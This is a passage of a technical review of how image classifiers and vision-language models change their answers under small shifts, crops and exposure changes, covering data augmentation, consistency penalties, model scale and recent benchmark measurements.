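Srivastava and colleagues argue that using CIFAR-10 does not make their findings less general, because the ImageNet networks in their main count already used the data augmentation and regularisation they tested. Those networks still had fragile regions at every size.

This is good evidence that the remedies do not eliminate fragile regions on ImageNet. Azulay and Weiss also found that networks remained sensitive to one-pixel shifts despite data augmentation in training. But the ImageNet count included no network trained without the remedies, so it cannot show whether they reduce fragile regions there, or by how much. The remedies also differed between networks. The standard training procedure for ResNet, which had the most fragile regions, does not use dropout, the regulariser that helped most on CIFAR-10.

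The missing comparison is feasible. Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception network on ImageNet with different remedies switched on, and measured its top-5 accuracy on whole pictures:

| Remedies in training | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.4% |
| Weight decay only | 86.4% |
| Data augmentation only | 90.4% |
| Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout | 93.9% |

Counting the fragile regions in these four versions would directly measure the effect of the remedies on ImageNet, but the counts would need a correction for accuracy. If r stayed constant, the rise in accuracy from 80.4% to 93.9% would by itself reduce flips in nearly complete pictures by 64%, four times the corresponding figure for the small AlexNet on CIFAR-10. Even a large drop in fragile regions could therefore be weak evidence of greater stability.

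So far, the evidence that data augmentation and regularisation reduce fragile regions comes from one small network and one dataset of very small pictures in ten categories. Given Zhang's results for VGG and DenseNet, they plausibly reduce fragile regions in other networks too, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

### Newer augmentations

Since 2019, engineers have adopted more elaborate forms of data augmentation. Mixup blends two training pictures and their labels. CutMix pastes a patch of one picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each picture occupies. RandAugment applies alterations chosen at random from a list, and AugMix combines several randomly altered copies of the same picture.

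No one seems to have published a count of fragile regions with any of these methods, or replicated the original CIFAR-10 experiment. Srivastava's later master's thesis, *On foveation of deep neural networks* (2019), studied inputs modelled on the human eye, in which detail decreases away from the centre. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum cite the 2019 experiment but looked for the smallest patch sufficient for recognition, rather than counting flips across a picture.

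Results on other measures of stability are mixed. In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) tested several augmentations on sequences of pictures that change gradually, through zooming, shifting, brightening and seven other kinds of change. They measured the flip rate, which is the chance that the classifier's label changes between neighbouring pictures in a sequence or, for changes such as noise, between the first picture and a later one. The baseline already included random crops and mirror images, so the comparison shows what the newer methods add to ordinary data augmentation.

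| Augmentation | Flip rate, CIFAR-10 | Flip rate, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (crops and mirror images) | 3.4% | 10.7% |
| Cutout (blanks out a patch) | 3.7% | 11.9% |
| Mixup | 2.9% | 9.5% |
| CutMix | 3.5% | 12.0% |
| AutoAugment (alterations chosen to maximise accuracy) | 3.6% | 11.2% |
| AugMix | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| PixMix (mixes in fractals and similar patterns) | 1.7% | 5.7% |

AugMix and PixMix halved the flip rate on CIFAR-10. Mixup helped a little, while Cutout, CutMix and AutoAugment made the networks slightly less stable on both datasets. *AugMix* (2019) reports that its method improved stability on ImageNet by about 20%.

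A more accurate network is not necessarily steadier. *IPMix* (2023) includes another pair of networks that happen to be almost equally accurate. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the network trained with Mixup had an error rate of 22.7%, and the one trained with CutMix had 22.9%. Their flip rates were 54.6 and 58.1, on a scale where AlexNet's is 100, so the Mixup network was steadier.

These flip rates are only indirect evidence about fragile regions, because each is an average over ten kinds of change. In Zhang's tests of an ordinary ResNet-50 on the ImageNet version, the flip rate was 4.9% for shifts but 17.4% for one type of noise. An augmentation that made a network more tolerant of noise could lower the average considerably even if the network's predictions flipped just as often under shifts.

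In an experiment on shifts that included RandAugment, Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, placed each CIFAR-10 picture on a larger plain background and measured accuracy with the picture in different positions, up to eight pixels from the centre in each direction. One version of ResNet-18 trained without data augmentation had an accuracy of 91.5% at the best position and 88.0% at the worst. After training with mirror images and random crops that moved the picture by at most four pixels, the figures were 96.0% and 95.6%.

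Networks without convolutional layers lost far more accuracy when the picture moved, in some cases 30% to 50% at the worst position, and needed stronger data augmentation. When Gunasekar combined crops with RandAugment, Mixup and random erasing, a vision transformer became about as accurate and as robust to shifts as the ResNets. It matched their robustness even for shifts larger than any in the training crops. Without the alterations that move the picture, the same combination made the transformer much more accurate but barely more robust to shifts.

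As in the test of Qwen3-VL-2B, accuracy can stay steady while the results for individual pictures change. In the ResNet-18 example, the network misclassified 4.0% of pictures at the best position and 4.4% at the worst. About 0.3% of pictures changed between right and wrong if the errors fell on almost the same pictures both times, and 8.4% if they fell on entirely different ones. Gunasekar's averages fit either case. The whole picture also stayed visible in every position, so nothing entered or left the view as it does when a crop moves.

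Even stability under simple shifts may depend on the test pictures. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) reports that, on CIFAR-10, stability learned through data augmentation weakened when test pictures had patches erased or were upside down.

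## Why does training on shifted crops not make networks stable?

Azulay and Weiss proposed that training on shifted crops makes a network stable mainly on pictures that resemble its training pictures. This would also explain why stability learned on CIFAR-10 weakened when pictures had erased patches or were upside down. They also argue that convolutional layers alone fail to ensure stability because most networks discard some positions between layers.

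### What the training loss covers

The loss is the number that training minimises. With shifted crops, it is the average error over shifted copies of the training pictures:

L = average over i and Δ of ℓ( f(T(xᵢ, Δ)), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is a training picture, yᵢ is its label, T(xᵢ, Δ) is the picture shifted by Δ, and ℓ is the error on that copy. If a network confidently gives the right label to every shifted copy of every training picture, the loss is close to zero, and the network's answers on those pictures are stable. The formula has no term for any other picture, so the loss would be just as low for a network whose answers on new photographs changed with every shift.

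Azulay and Weiss therefore distinguish full from partial translation invariance. A fully invariant classifier gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, even if the pattern is unfamiliar. One example is a classifier that uses only a picture's power spectrum, which measures how much coarse and fine detail the picture contains but not where the detail is.

A partially invariant classifier keeps the same label for a shifted pattern only if that pattern was in the training set or is similar to one that was. For example, a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, compares a new picture with stored training examples. If engineers train it on copies of a dog picture in every position, it recognises that dog anywhere. But a different dog may resemble one stored example before a shift and another after it, so its label can change.

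Neural networks do not store their training pictures, and their accuracy generalises to new ones. Experiments are needed to show whether their stability generalises equally well. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) still describes networks trained on crops and shifts as having learned to "memorize invariance".

### Typical and atypical pictures

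Azulay and Weiss measured the instability of six trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They used the crop protocol, the black-background protocol and two variations on the black-background protocol. In one, they filled the area around the reduced photograph with colours blended from nearby pixels, which avoids a hard black edge. In the other, they left the photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101 pixels on a side.

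Labels changed under all the protocols, but at very different rates. In four of the five networks with published crop figures, a one-pixel crop shift changed the top label for 5% to 7% of pictures. In the fifth, a version of ResNet-50, the rate was 14%. On the black background, the rates for the same five networks were 11% to 29%.

The networks had not been trained on small photographs on black backgrounds, so the unfamiliar input could have caused the higher rates. Azulay and Weiss anticipated this criticism, which Gunasekar later made. They answered that the results still rule out full invariance, because a fully invariant network would be stable on unfamiliar images too.

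They then varied the size of the photograph on the background to make the pictures more or less familiar to the networks. When the photograph was about 220 pixels wide, close to the standard input size for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, the rate for the more modern networks was about 30%. Unfamiliar size may not be the only cause of the increase, since one pixel is also a larger fraction of a small photograph and shrinking removes detail.

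A more direct test used ordinary crops, like those used in training. Azulay and Weiss described each picture by the output of ResNet-50's second-to-last layer. They defined a picture's typicality as the average correlation between its description and those of the ten most similar training pictures. A close-up of a dog's face in the centre of the frame scored high, while a distant dog among several other objects scored low.

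The chance that a one-pixel shift would change the label was close to zero for the most typical pictures and close to 30% for the least typical. Three different networks showed the same pattern, which makes sense if it comes from the training pictures they shared.

But atypical pictures are probably also harder to classify, and a network switches labels more easily when it gives two of them similar probabilities. The average change in probability followed the same pattern as the label changes, but this does not rule out low confidence as the cause, because a probability already close to 100% tends to change little. Azulay and Weiss also checked whether one network's confidence in a picture predicted how sensitive the others were to shifts. It did, but apparently less well than typicality, so low confidence is probably only part of the explanation.

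Although there are many training pictures, they also cover object sizes and positions unevenly. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that nearly all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. Their statistical tests showed unevenness in other categories too. They call this photographers' bias. A network can do well on such pictures without learning to recognise a small terrier near the edge of the frame, let alone consistently.

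### What networks learn from a particular augmentation

The typicality test compares pictures using a network that has already been trained. To see the effect of training, Azulay and Weiss trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in three ways: without data augmentation, with pictures shrunk and moved around a black background, and with pictures enlarged and cropped. They measured each network's stability on pictures of many sizes.

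Both kinds of augmentation made the networks more stable, but mainly for pictures altered in the same way as in training. Training on enlarged crops did little for shrunken pictures, and vice versa. Azulay and Weiss saw no sign that the networks had learned to ignore position in general. These results are stronger evidence for their explanation than the typicality test, because the networks differed only in their training. However, the results come from one architecture and one collection of small pictures.

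*Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) separated the effect of crops on accuracy from their effect on stability, using ImageNet. An 18-layer ResNet trained without augmentation had a top-1 accuracy of 63.5%. Random shifts of up to 30% of the image raised it to 69.1%, and full random cropping, which also varies the size, raised it to 70.1%. Shifts alone therefore gave more than four-fifths of the improvement from full cropping.

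The effect on stability was much smaller. Bouchacourt and colleagues measured how much the network's representation of a picture changed when the picture was shifted, relative to the usual difference between the representations of two unrelated pictures. Training on ImageNet without augmentation made the representations much more stable than in an untrained network, and adding standard augmentation made them only slightly more stable. They concluded that networks learn stability mostly from the natural variety of the training pictures.

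Training on shifted crops made networks only slightly more stable, even on the training pictures, where Azulay and Weiss's argument predicts the largest gain. This result is compatible with their argument because the loss depends only on the final answer. A network can label every copy of a training picture correctly while its internal representation still changes from copy to copy.

### The case for stronger augmentation

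Gunasekar's results are the best evidence that data augmentation can make networks robust to larger shifts than those used in training. Her ResNet-18 coped with eight-pixel shifts after training on crops shifted by at most four pixels, and even one-pixel crops made convolutional networks almost perfectly robust to eight-pixel shifts. On TinyImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes, training with four-pixel crops made convolutional networks robust to shifts of up to 16 pixels.

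Gunasekar calls this "meta generalization", since learning about small shifts carries over to large ones. This generalization was limited in networks without convolutional layers. On TinyImageNet, even with strong augmentation, a vision transformer began to lose accuracy when the horizontal and vertical shifts added up to more than 20 pixels, and a simpler network without convolutions began to lose accuracy at 14. *Data Augmentation* (2026) explains mathematically why training on only part of a family of transformations can succeed, but it addresses overall performance rather than the stability of individual answers.

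The two experiments changed different things, which could explain why these results seem to contradict the finding that augmentation helps mainly within its own range. Gunasekar kept every picture at the same size and on the same plain background in both training and testing, so a shifted test picture looked just like a training picture apart from its position. Azulay and Weiss also changed the size, which alters the patterns that the network's filters receive. A network could easily learn to ignore the position of familiar-looking pictures without becoming stable on unfamiliar ones.

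Gunasekar also deliberately used a different standard of success, measuring average accuracy at each position instead of strict invariance. She points out that a network could pass her test by learning a separate cat detector for every location. Her standard is reasonable for someone who wants a classifier to work wherever the object is, but average accuracy can stay steady even when the answers for individual pictures change.

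Data augmentation can make average accuracy almost independent of position, at least for small pictures that stay fully in view. The evidence that it can also remove fragile regions is much weaker, because ImageNet networks trained on random crops still have them.

### How cropping changes size

Random cropping changes the apparent size of objects as well as their position. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* that it makes objects look larger in training than in testing. Stretching a random crop to fill the network's input enlarges whatever is in it, whereas testing uses a large central square.

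If the training crop has a side σ times that of the photograph, then for a square photograph

size in testing / size in training = σ × 256/224

The standard procedure selects crops covering 8% to 100% of the photograph's area, so σ lies between 0.28 and 1. An object in a test picture can therefore appear at about a third of its training size to slightly more than its training size, averaging about 0.80 times its training size.

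The mismatch lowers accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels classified 77.0% of test pictures correctly at that size and 78.4% when Touvron and colleagues enlarged the test pictures to 288 pixels. With further enlargement, accuracy eventually fell, reaching 76.6% at 448 pixels. By Azulay and Weiss's reasoning, unfamiliar sizes should also make the network less stable, but Touvron and colleagues measured only accuracy.

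The range of object sizes in training helps explain the results on black backgrounds. Random cropping can make an object larger than it is in the whole photograph, but it rarely makes it smaller. In a photograph shrunk to 100 pixels, objects are less than half the smallest size they normally have in this kind of training.

The range of crop sizes used in training may also help explain why small regions are fragile more often. In a photograph of 375 by 500 pixels, the smallest standard training crop has a side of about 122 pixels, or P = 33%. Regions at P = 20% are smaller, so a network trained this way is never trained on such close-ups. Training procedures differed among the networks that Srivastava and colleagues tested, so the exact limit may not apply to all of them. Unfamiliar size also cannot be the whole explanation, because some regions at P = 80% are fragile too, and that size is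 well within the training range.

### Classes that lose accuracy

Stronger cropping can also harm some classes while raising average accuracy. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet many times, allowing smaller and smaller crops. Averaged over 20 networks per setting, accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown".

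They trace part of the harm to crops that no longer match their labels. Even when a crop from an image of one object shows only something that belongs to another class, the network is trained to give the original label. A network that learns to do this perfectly must be wrong about what the crop shows. The crop size below which this happens varies by class, but engineers normally use the same range of crop sizes for every class.

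Weight decay and dropout had similar uneven effects, even though neither alters the pictures. For 4.5% of the classes, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that random cropping improved ResNet-50's accuracy. The test rejected the same hypothesis about weight decay for 30.3% of the classes.

In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the apparent damage from cropping to ambiguous labels. Many ImageNet photographs could reasonably have several labels, but the standard test accepts only one. For the 50 classes that strong cropping hurt most, average accuracy fell by 5% under the original labels but only 1% when any plausible label counted as correct. Under this more lenient standard, accuracy on the "barn spider" class was highest with the strongest cropping.

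Cropping still did some real harm, because a tight crop of a car can look like a typical picture from the "wheel" class, so the network learns to call wheels cars. Kirichenko and colleagues found that weakening the cropping of classes like "car", rather than of "wheel", raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%.

Such confusions could create fragile regions as well as errors. If a network has learned from training that a close-up of a wheel may be labelled either "wheel" or "car", it will give the two labels similar scores for that image, and a small shift could reverse their order. Nobody seems to have tested whether fragile regions are more common in these classes.

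### Penalising different answers

Training with ordinary augmentation calculates the error on each crop separately, so it never compares a network's outputs for two versions of the same picture. It also covers few of the possible crops. A square of 224 × 224 pixels fits into a photograph of 256 × 256 in 33 × 33 = 1,089 positions, and varying the crop size adds more. A network that trains for 88 epochs, as in the experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues, usually receives only 88 crops of each photograph, and few of these are neighbours.

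A consistency loss adds the missing comparison. For a picture x and an altered copy x′, training minimises

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ D( f(x′), f(x) )

D measures how much the two sets of label probabilities differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The penalty is a form of regularisation, but unlike weight decay or dropout, it directly penalises instability.

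Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a 32-layer ResNet. They measured adversarial accuracy over 775 combinations of shifts of up to three pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees. Some training runs used one random altered copy of each picture, and others used the worst of ten.

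| Altered copies in training | Consistency penalty | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shifts, no rotations | No | 92.1% | 9.5% |
| Random shifts and rotations | No | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| Random shifts and rotations | Yes | 89.5% | 73.2% |
| Worst of ten | No | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Worst of ten | Yes | 90.4% | 77.5% |

With random copies, the penalty raised adversarial accuracy by about 15 percentage points and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by less than half a point. The result was almost the same (73.5%) when the altered copies were used only in the penalty and not in the classification error, so most of the gain evidently came from comparing the altered copies with the originals. But the test combined shifts with large rotations, so it does not show how much the penalty helps with shifts alone.

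*Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* (Botev, Bauer and De, 2022) applied a similar penalty to random crops and mirror images on ImageNet. A 101-layer network reached 78.2% accuracy with one altered copy of each picture per training step, 79.3% with eight copies, and 80.1% with eight copies and the penalty. Its probabilities for different copies also became more alike.

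When they averaged the network's scores over the eight copies and required only the average to give the right label, accuracy dropped to 69.6%, and the network's answers for individual copies agreed less. High scores on a few copies could determine the average, so the network did not need to classify the others correctly. Adding the penalty raised accuracy to 80.4%.

Like ordinary augmentation, these penalties were applied only to training pictures, so the argument of Azulay and Weiss applies to them too. There is some evidence, though, that they also make networks more stable on other pictures. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) reports that stability learned from data alone became unreliable when the test pictures changed in character, whereas stability learned with a penalty held up even under severe changes. Part of the reason may be that the network became less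 sensitive to every kind of change in its input, which could be a drawback if a task depends on fine detail.

A consistency loss also needs no labels, so engineers could apply it to large numbers of unlabelled pictures, including the unusual compositions that ImageNet lacks. This would directly address the lack of variety, though the network would still have to learn what the objects are from another source.

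Two random crops of one photograph may show different objects, such as a wheel and a whole car, and a penalty for answering differently would then push the network towards the same answer for both. Yang and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, stability need not reduce ordinary accuracy if the alterations leave the correct label unchanged. Shifting a crop by one pixel almost always leaves the label unchanged. A penalty on neighbouring crops would therefore be a natural remedy to test, but no one seems to have trained a network this way and counted its fragile regions.

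### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements mostly concern vision-language models. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, frequently failed after shifts of a few pixels or harmless rewording of a question. It also reports that the stability of small open models on a question could be used to predict with high precision whether much larger closed models would answer it correctly. This resembles the earlier finding that different networks are unstable on the same atypical pictures, although it could also arise because some questions are hard for all the models.

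Models that reason in words have a further source of instability. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a slight difference in a picture changes a model's internal activity, an effect that can build up as the model writes out its reasoning until the final answer changes. Their remedy, which requires no retraining, compares pairs of nearly identical pictures that led to different answers to find the patterns of activity behind the change. It then weakens those patterns at steps where the model is uncertain.

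## Do larger models and training sets remove the problem?

Larger models and training sets have not removed the instability. When an image shifts by one pixel, the best large classifiers change their labels less than half as often as ResNet-50, but they still change some. Larger models that answer questions about pictures are sometimes less stable than smaller ones.

Azulay and Weiss's explanation gives reason to hope that scale would help. If networks are unstable mainly on pictures unlike their training pictures, a large and varied enough training set should leave few such pictures. Gunasekar suggested that with extremely large datasets, robustness might come from the amount of data rather than the network's design. Shifman and Weiss tested this idea with crop shifts.

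### Labels under small crop shifts

Shifman and Weiss used 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which the object stays inside every crop. They tested ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that comes in several sizes, both trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures. They also tested DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels, and OpenCLIP, which learned by matching 2 billion pictures to their captions. They describe DINOv2's training set as billions of pictures, but Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the figure as 142 million in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*.

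The table gives the share of pictures whose label survived every crop shift up to a given size.

| Model | Training pictures | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.28 million | 86.5% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 69.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T (small) | 1.28 million | 89.8% | 82.4% | 78.8% | 75.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L (large) | 1.28 million | 94.4% | 89.8% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 93.5% | 88.5% | 86.3% | 84.2% |
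| OpenCLIP | 2 billion | 85.4% | 74.6% | 69.4% | 65.3% |

OpenCLIP had by far the most training data but was no steadier than ResNet-50. The comparison may be a little unfair to OpenCLIP, because Shifman and Weiss measured its accuracy (69.3%) by finding the most similar labelled pictures, whereas most of the other models had a trained final layer. They note that more accurate models tend to be steadier. DINOv2 was much steadier than ResNet-50, but ConvNeXt-L was at least as steady as DINOv2 with less than 1% as many training pictures. With 1,000 test pictures, the one-point difference between DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L could be due to chance.

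This experiment gives clearer evidence for the effect of model size than for that of data, because ConvNeXt-T and the larger ConvNeXt-L share a design and a training set. Under a single random one-pixel shift, the small model changed its label for 3.9% of pictures and the large one for 2.1%, a fall of 47%. Accuracy rose from 78.3% to 83.5%, but that would reduce label changes by only about 19% if the large model's results on neighbouring crops were no more closely related than the small model's. The larger network therefore seems to be steadier for reasons beyond its higher accuracy.

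A larger network can be more fragile than a smaller one of a different design. Michaeli and Soudry compared several vision transformers under crop shifts, measuring the share of pictures each network classified correctly under every shift. The plain vision transformer, ViT-Base, degraded the most, although it has 86 million weights and was at least three times as large as the others.

All the models do worse as the allowed shift grows, partly because the number of shifted crops rises from eight within one pixel to 360 within nine. Under a single random shift, DINOv2's consistency fell only from 97.6% at the one-pixel limit to 95.9% at the nine-pixel limit. Shifman and Weiss made labels steadier under one-pixel shifts with a redesigned network and with a method of selecting crops, neither of which depends on more data.

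### Where the 40% figure comes from

*Lost in Translation* reports in its summary that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40% of test images in the best models. This figure comes from testing whether an image and its shifted copy have the same closest match, not whether they get the same label. At least one one-pixel shift changed the closest match for 38% of images with DINOv2 and 43% with OpenCLIP. The corresponding rates for labels were 6.5% and 14.6%.

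The 40% figure is also a worst case over several shifts. One random shift changed DINOv2's match 15% of the time and OpenCLIP's 18%. Allowing shifts of up to nine pixels raised the worst-case rates to 73% and 78%.

Models with large training sets compare better on this test than on the label test. ResNet-50's match changed for 54% of pictures, so OpenCLIP's representation was steadier than ResNet-50's, even though its labels were not. A plain vision transformer trained only on ImageNet did worst, at 63%. DINOv2 is also a vision transformer, so its much lower rate could reflect its larger training set, although its size and training method may also have contributed.

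More data may not help much with one cause of the instability. When Shifman and Weiss slid a crop sideways across a photograph of a black widow spider, DINOv2's probability for the correct label rose and fell repeatedly. They attribute these swings to how a vision transformer divides its input into non-overlapping patches. As the crop moves, the patch boundaries cut the spider in different places.

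Average scores can hide all of this. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2 on segmentation (labelling each part of a picture). The score, an average overlap between the predicted and true areas, was 0.762 on the original pictures and 0.760 after a cyclic shift. The paper's explanation is that a final layer trained on enough data learns to ignore the parts of the representation that depend on position. The layer may not learn to do this in specialised uses with little data, such as materials science.

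### Models that answer questions about pictures

Most recent large models take a picture and a written question and answer in words. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya tested several of them in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*. In one example, they asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. It answered yes for the original picture but no after a cyclic shift of two pixels to the left. Its probability for the answer varied widely between shifts, so the answer did not change merely because yes and no were almost equally likely.

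The main measurements used eight cyclic shifts per picture, of 4 to 16 pixels to the left or right. On 560 pictures from NaturalBench, a set of questions that people find simple but models often get wrong, at least one shift changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of pictures and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 17%. A single shift changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 7% of Gemini's. Adding a black border or cropping the edges had almost the same effect.

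The much smaller open models were about as stable. A shift affected 17% of pictures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 14% for two other models and 11% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The comparison is rough because the open models answered all 7,600 questions in the set. LLaVA-1.5-7B also shrinks every picture to 336 by 336 pixels, so a 16-pixel shift in a picture 1,024 pixels wide becomes only about five pixels in its input.

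Wani and colleagues measured a similar figure, 16.8%, for Qwen3-VL-2B on SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions. Padding or cropping affected 16.9% of pictures, and at least one of 24 alterations changed the answer for 37.6%. The alterations included 30-degree rotations and three copies with misleading text written across them, such as "Answer is B", so the 37.6% is not a rate for small shifts. Text can account for most of such a total. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' experiment, at least one alteration changed GPT-4o's answer for 93% of pictures, and text alone accounted for 92%.

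### Size and stability in open models

Wani and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the same family. The figures in the last column include the text overlays, and the Gemma test used 30 alterations per picture rather than 24, so comparisons between families are unreliable.

| Model | Weights | Accuracy | Pictures with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 61.7% | 37.6% |
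| Qwen3-VL | 4 billion | 65.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 65.7% | 39.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5 billion | 33.0% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 billion | 55.9% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3 | 4 billion | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 53.0% | 67.1% |

The smallest model in each family was the most stable. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was the least stable in its family, at 54.7%, but Wani and colleagues do not rely on this result because the model's accuracy was only 44.1% under the scoring method.

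The LLaVA-OneVision result may be weak evidence about stability, because a model that ignores the picture gives the same answer however the picture changes. The small model scored 33%, and guessing among the four options would give 25%, which suggests that it often made little use of the picture.

The Gemma result is harder to dismiss. The two models' accuracies, 47% and 53%, are equally far from one half, so p(1 − p) is the same for both. Accuracy alone would therefore predict no change in flips between right and wrong, yet the share of pictures affected by cyclic shifts alone rose from 22.9% to 35.5%. Wani and colleagues suggest that larger models have sharper but more fragile boundaries between answers.

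In some comparisons, though, the larger model was steadier. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that in an older Qwen family, shifts affected 24% of pictures with the 3-billion-parameter model and 17% with the 7-billion one. Within Qwen3-VL, the 8-billion model was steadier than the 4-billion one. The results therefore support only the weaker conclusion that making one of these models larger does not reliably make it steadier.

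Liu and colleagues found that the effect of model size also depends on how the model was trained. They tested six models from the CLIP and DINOv2 families under nine common alterations, including compression, blur and changes of brightness, but no shifts. For each picture, they measured the radius of the smallest ball containing the representations of all its altered copies. A radius of 0 means every copy has the same representation, and a radius of 1 means the representations point evenly in all directions. Larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones, with larger radii, while the larger of the two DINOv2 models was consistently more stable than the smaller.

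### Newer commercial models

The most recent measurements of this kind are for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both from 2026. Jung and colleagues gave them physics questions with pictures, then made 15 copies of each picture with slightly different exposure. At least one copy changed GPT-5.5's answer on 9.6% of questions and Claude Opus 4.8's on 21.7%. Two smaller open models had far higher rates, 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% for Gemma-3-12B.

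The more accurate models had lower flip rates, but accuracy does not fully explain the differences between models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 93.2% and 91.8% of the original questions correctly, yet their flip rates differed by much more.

These exposure changes were larger than a one-pixel shift. Each copy was about half a photographic stop brighter or darker, which is roughly 40% to 60% more light or about a third less. A person would still see the same diagram but might well notice the difference.

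A bigger difficulty is that commercial models can give different answers to the same request. Jung and colleagues removed this randomness from the open models, and repeating one complete experiment reproduced all 1,040 outputs exactly. They could remove it from the other models only where the option existed. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that in a different task, judging whether a portrait was made by AI, 9.1% of GPT-5.5's answers changed through run-to-run noise alone.

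Noise at that rate cannot have affected every attempt at the physics questions, since 15 attempts together changed only 9.6% of the answers. But a little noise on the hardest questions could account for a good part of those changes. To separate the effect of noise from that of altering the pictures, researchers would need to send each unaltered picture 15 times as well.

Some evidence suggests that the flips were not spread at random across the questions. Of the 41 questions on which GPT-5.5 changed its answer, Qwen3-VL-8B also changed its answer on 31, compared with about 20 expected if the two models' flips were unrelated. Both models may be sensitive to the same pictures, or both may be unsure about the same questions.

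GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 already have successors. No one seems to have published a test of small shifts on any model released in the second half of 2026.

### Fine-tuning large models for stability

Engineers can also train an existing large model a little further with stability as an explicit goal. Liu and colleagues did this with a CLIP model and 20,000 unlabelled ImageNet pictures. If f is the original model, f′ the fine-tuned one and x′ an altered copy of picture x, training minimises the average of

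−cos( f′(x), f′(x′) ) − λ cos( f(x), f′(x) )

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. The first term rewards the model for representing a picture and its altered copy alike. On its own, it would also reward a useless model that gave every picture the same representation. The second term prevents this by keeping the new representations close to the old ones, and λ sets the weight of this term.

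With λ = 1, the model became steadier and its accuracy on unaltered pictures hardly changed. It also became steadier on Food101, a collection of food photographs not used in fine-tuning. This suggests that a penalty can make a model steadier beyond its training pictures, which ordinary augmentation often fails to do. But the main experiment altered pictures by compressing them, and the method might work less well for shifts.

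*Probing CLIP's Comprehension of 360-Degree Textual and Visual Semantics* (2026) tested fine-tuning CLIP models on shifted 360-degree panoramas. A panorama's left and right edges meet, so a cyclic shift is the same as turning to face another way. After fine-tuning with shifts in multiples of 32 pixels, the models' scores for how well a caption matched a panorama stayed within a set tolerance at seven other shift distances, from 110 to 710 pixels. The statistical test covered only the typical change in score, so scores for some panoramas could still be unstable.

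Neither experiment trained a large model to be stable under crop shifts.

### How these failures compare with fragile regions

No one seems to have made correctness maps for DINOv2, OpenCLIP or any model that answers questions, so the results above are indirect evidence about fragile regions. How indirect they are depends on what each experiment measured.

Most of these tests also count changes from one wrong answer to another, which do not make a region fragile. Cyclic shifts changed 6.2% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers. Roughly three-quarters of those changes (about 4.7 percentage points) were between right and wrong and would count towards fragility.

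The task matters more, and naming the main object is not the hardest one for these models. When Rosenfeld and colleagues sorted SEED-Bench questions by type, at least one small shift changed the answer to 31% of counting questions but only 16% of questions about what an object was. The overall rate of 21% is therefore higher than the rate for the questions most like image classification.

The shift tests on question-answering models also used a different kind of shift, a cyclic one, which leaves a visible seam. These shifts covered more pixels than those in the ImageNet tests, but the pictures were often larger too. In a picture 1,024 pixels wide, a shift of 4 to 16 pixels is 0.4% to 1.6% of the width, equivalent to about one to three and a half pixels in a 224-pixel crop.

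The number of attempts also varies:

| Model | Task | Change | Attempts per picture | Pictures with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Naming an object | One-pixel crop shift | 8 | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o | NaturalBench questions | Cyclic shift of 4–16 pixels | 8 | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | SEED-Bench questions | Cyclic shift of 4–16 pixels | 8 | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Physics questions | Exposure | 15 | 9.6% |
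| Claude Opus 4.8 | Physics questions | Exposure | 15 | 21.7% |

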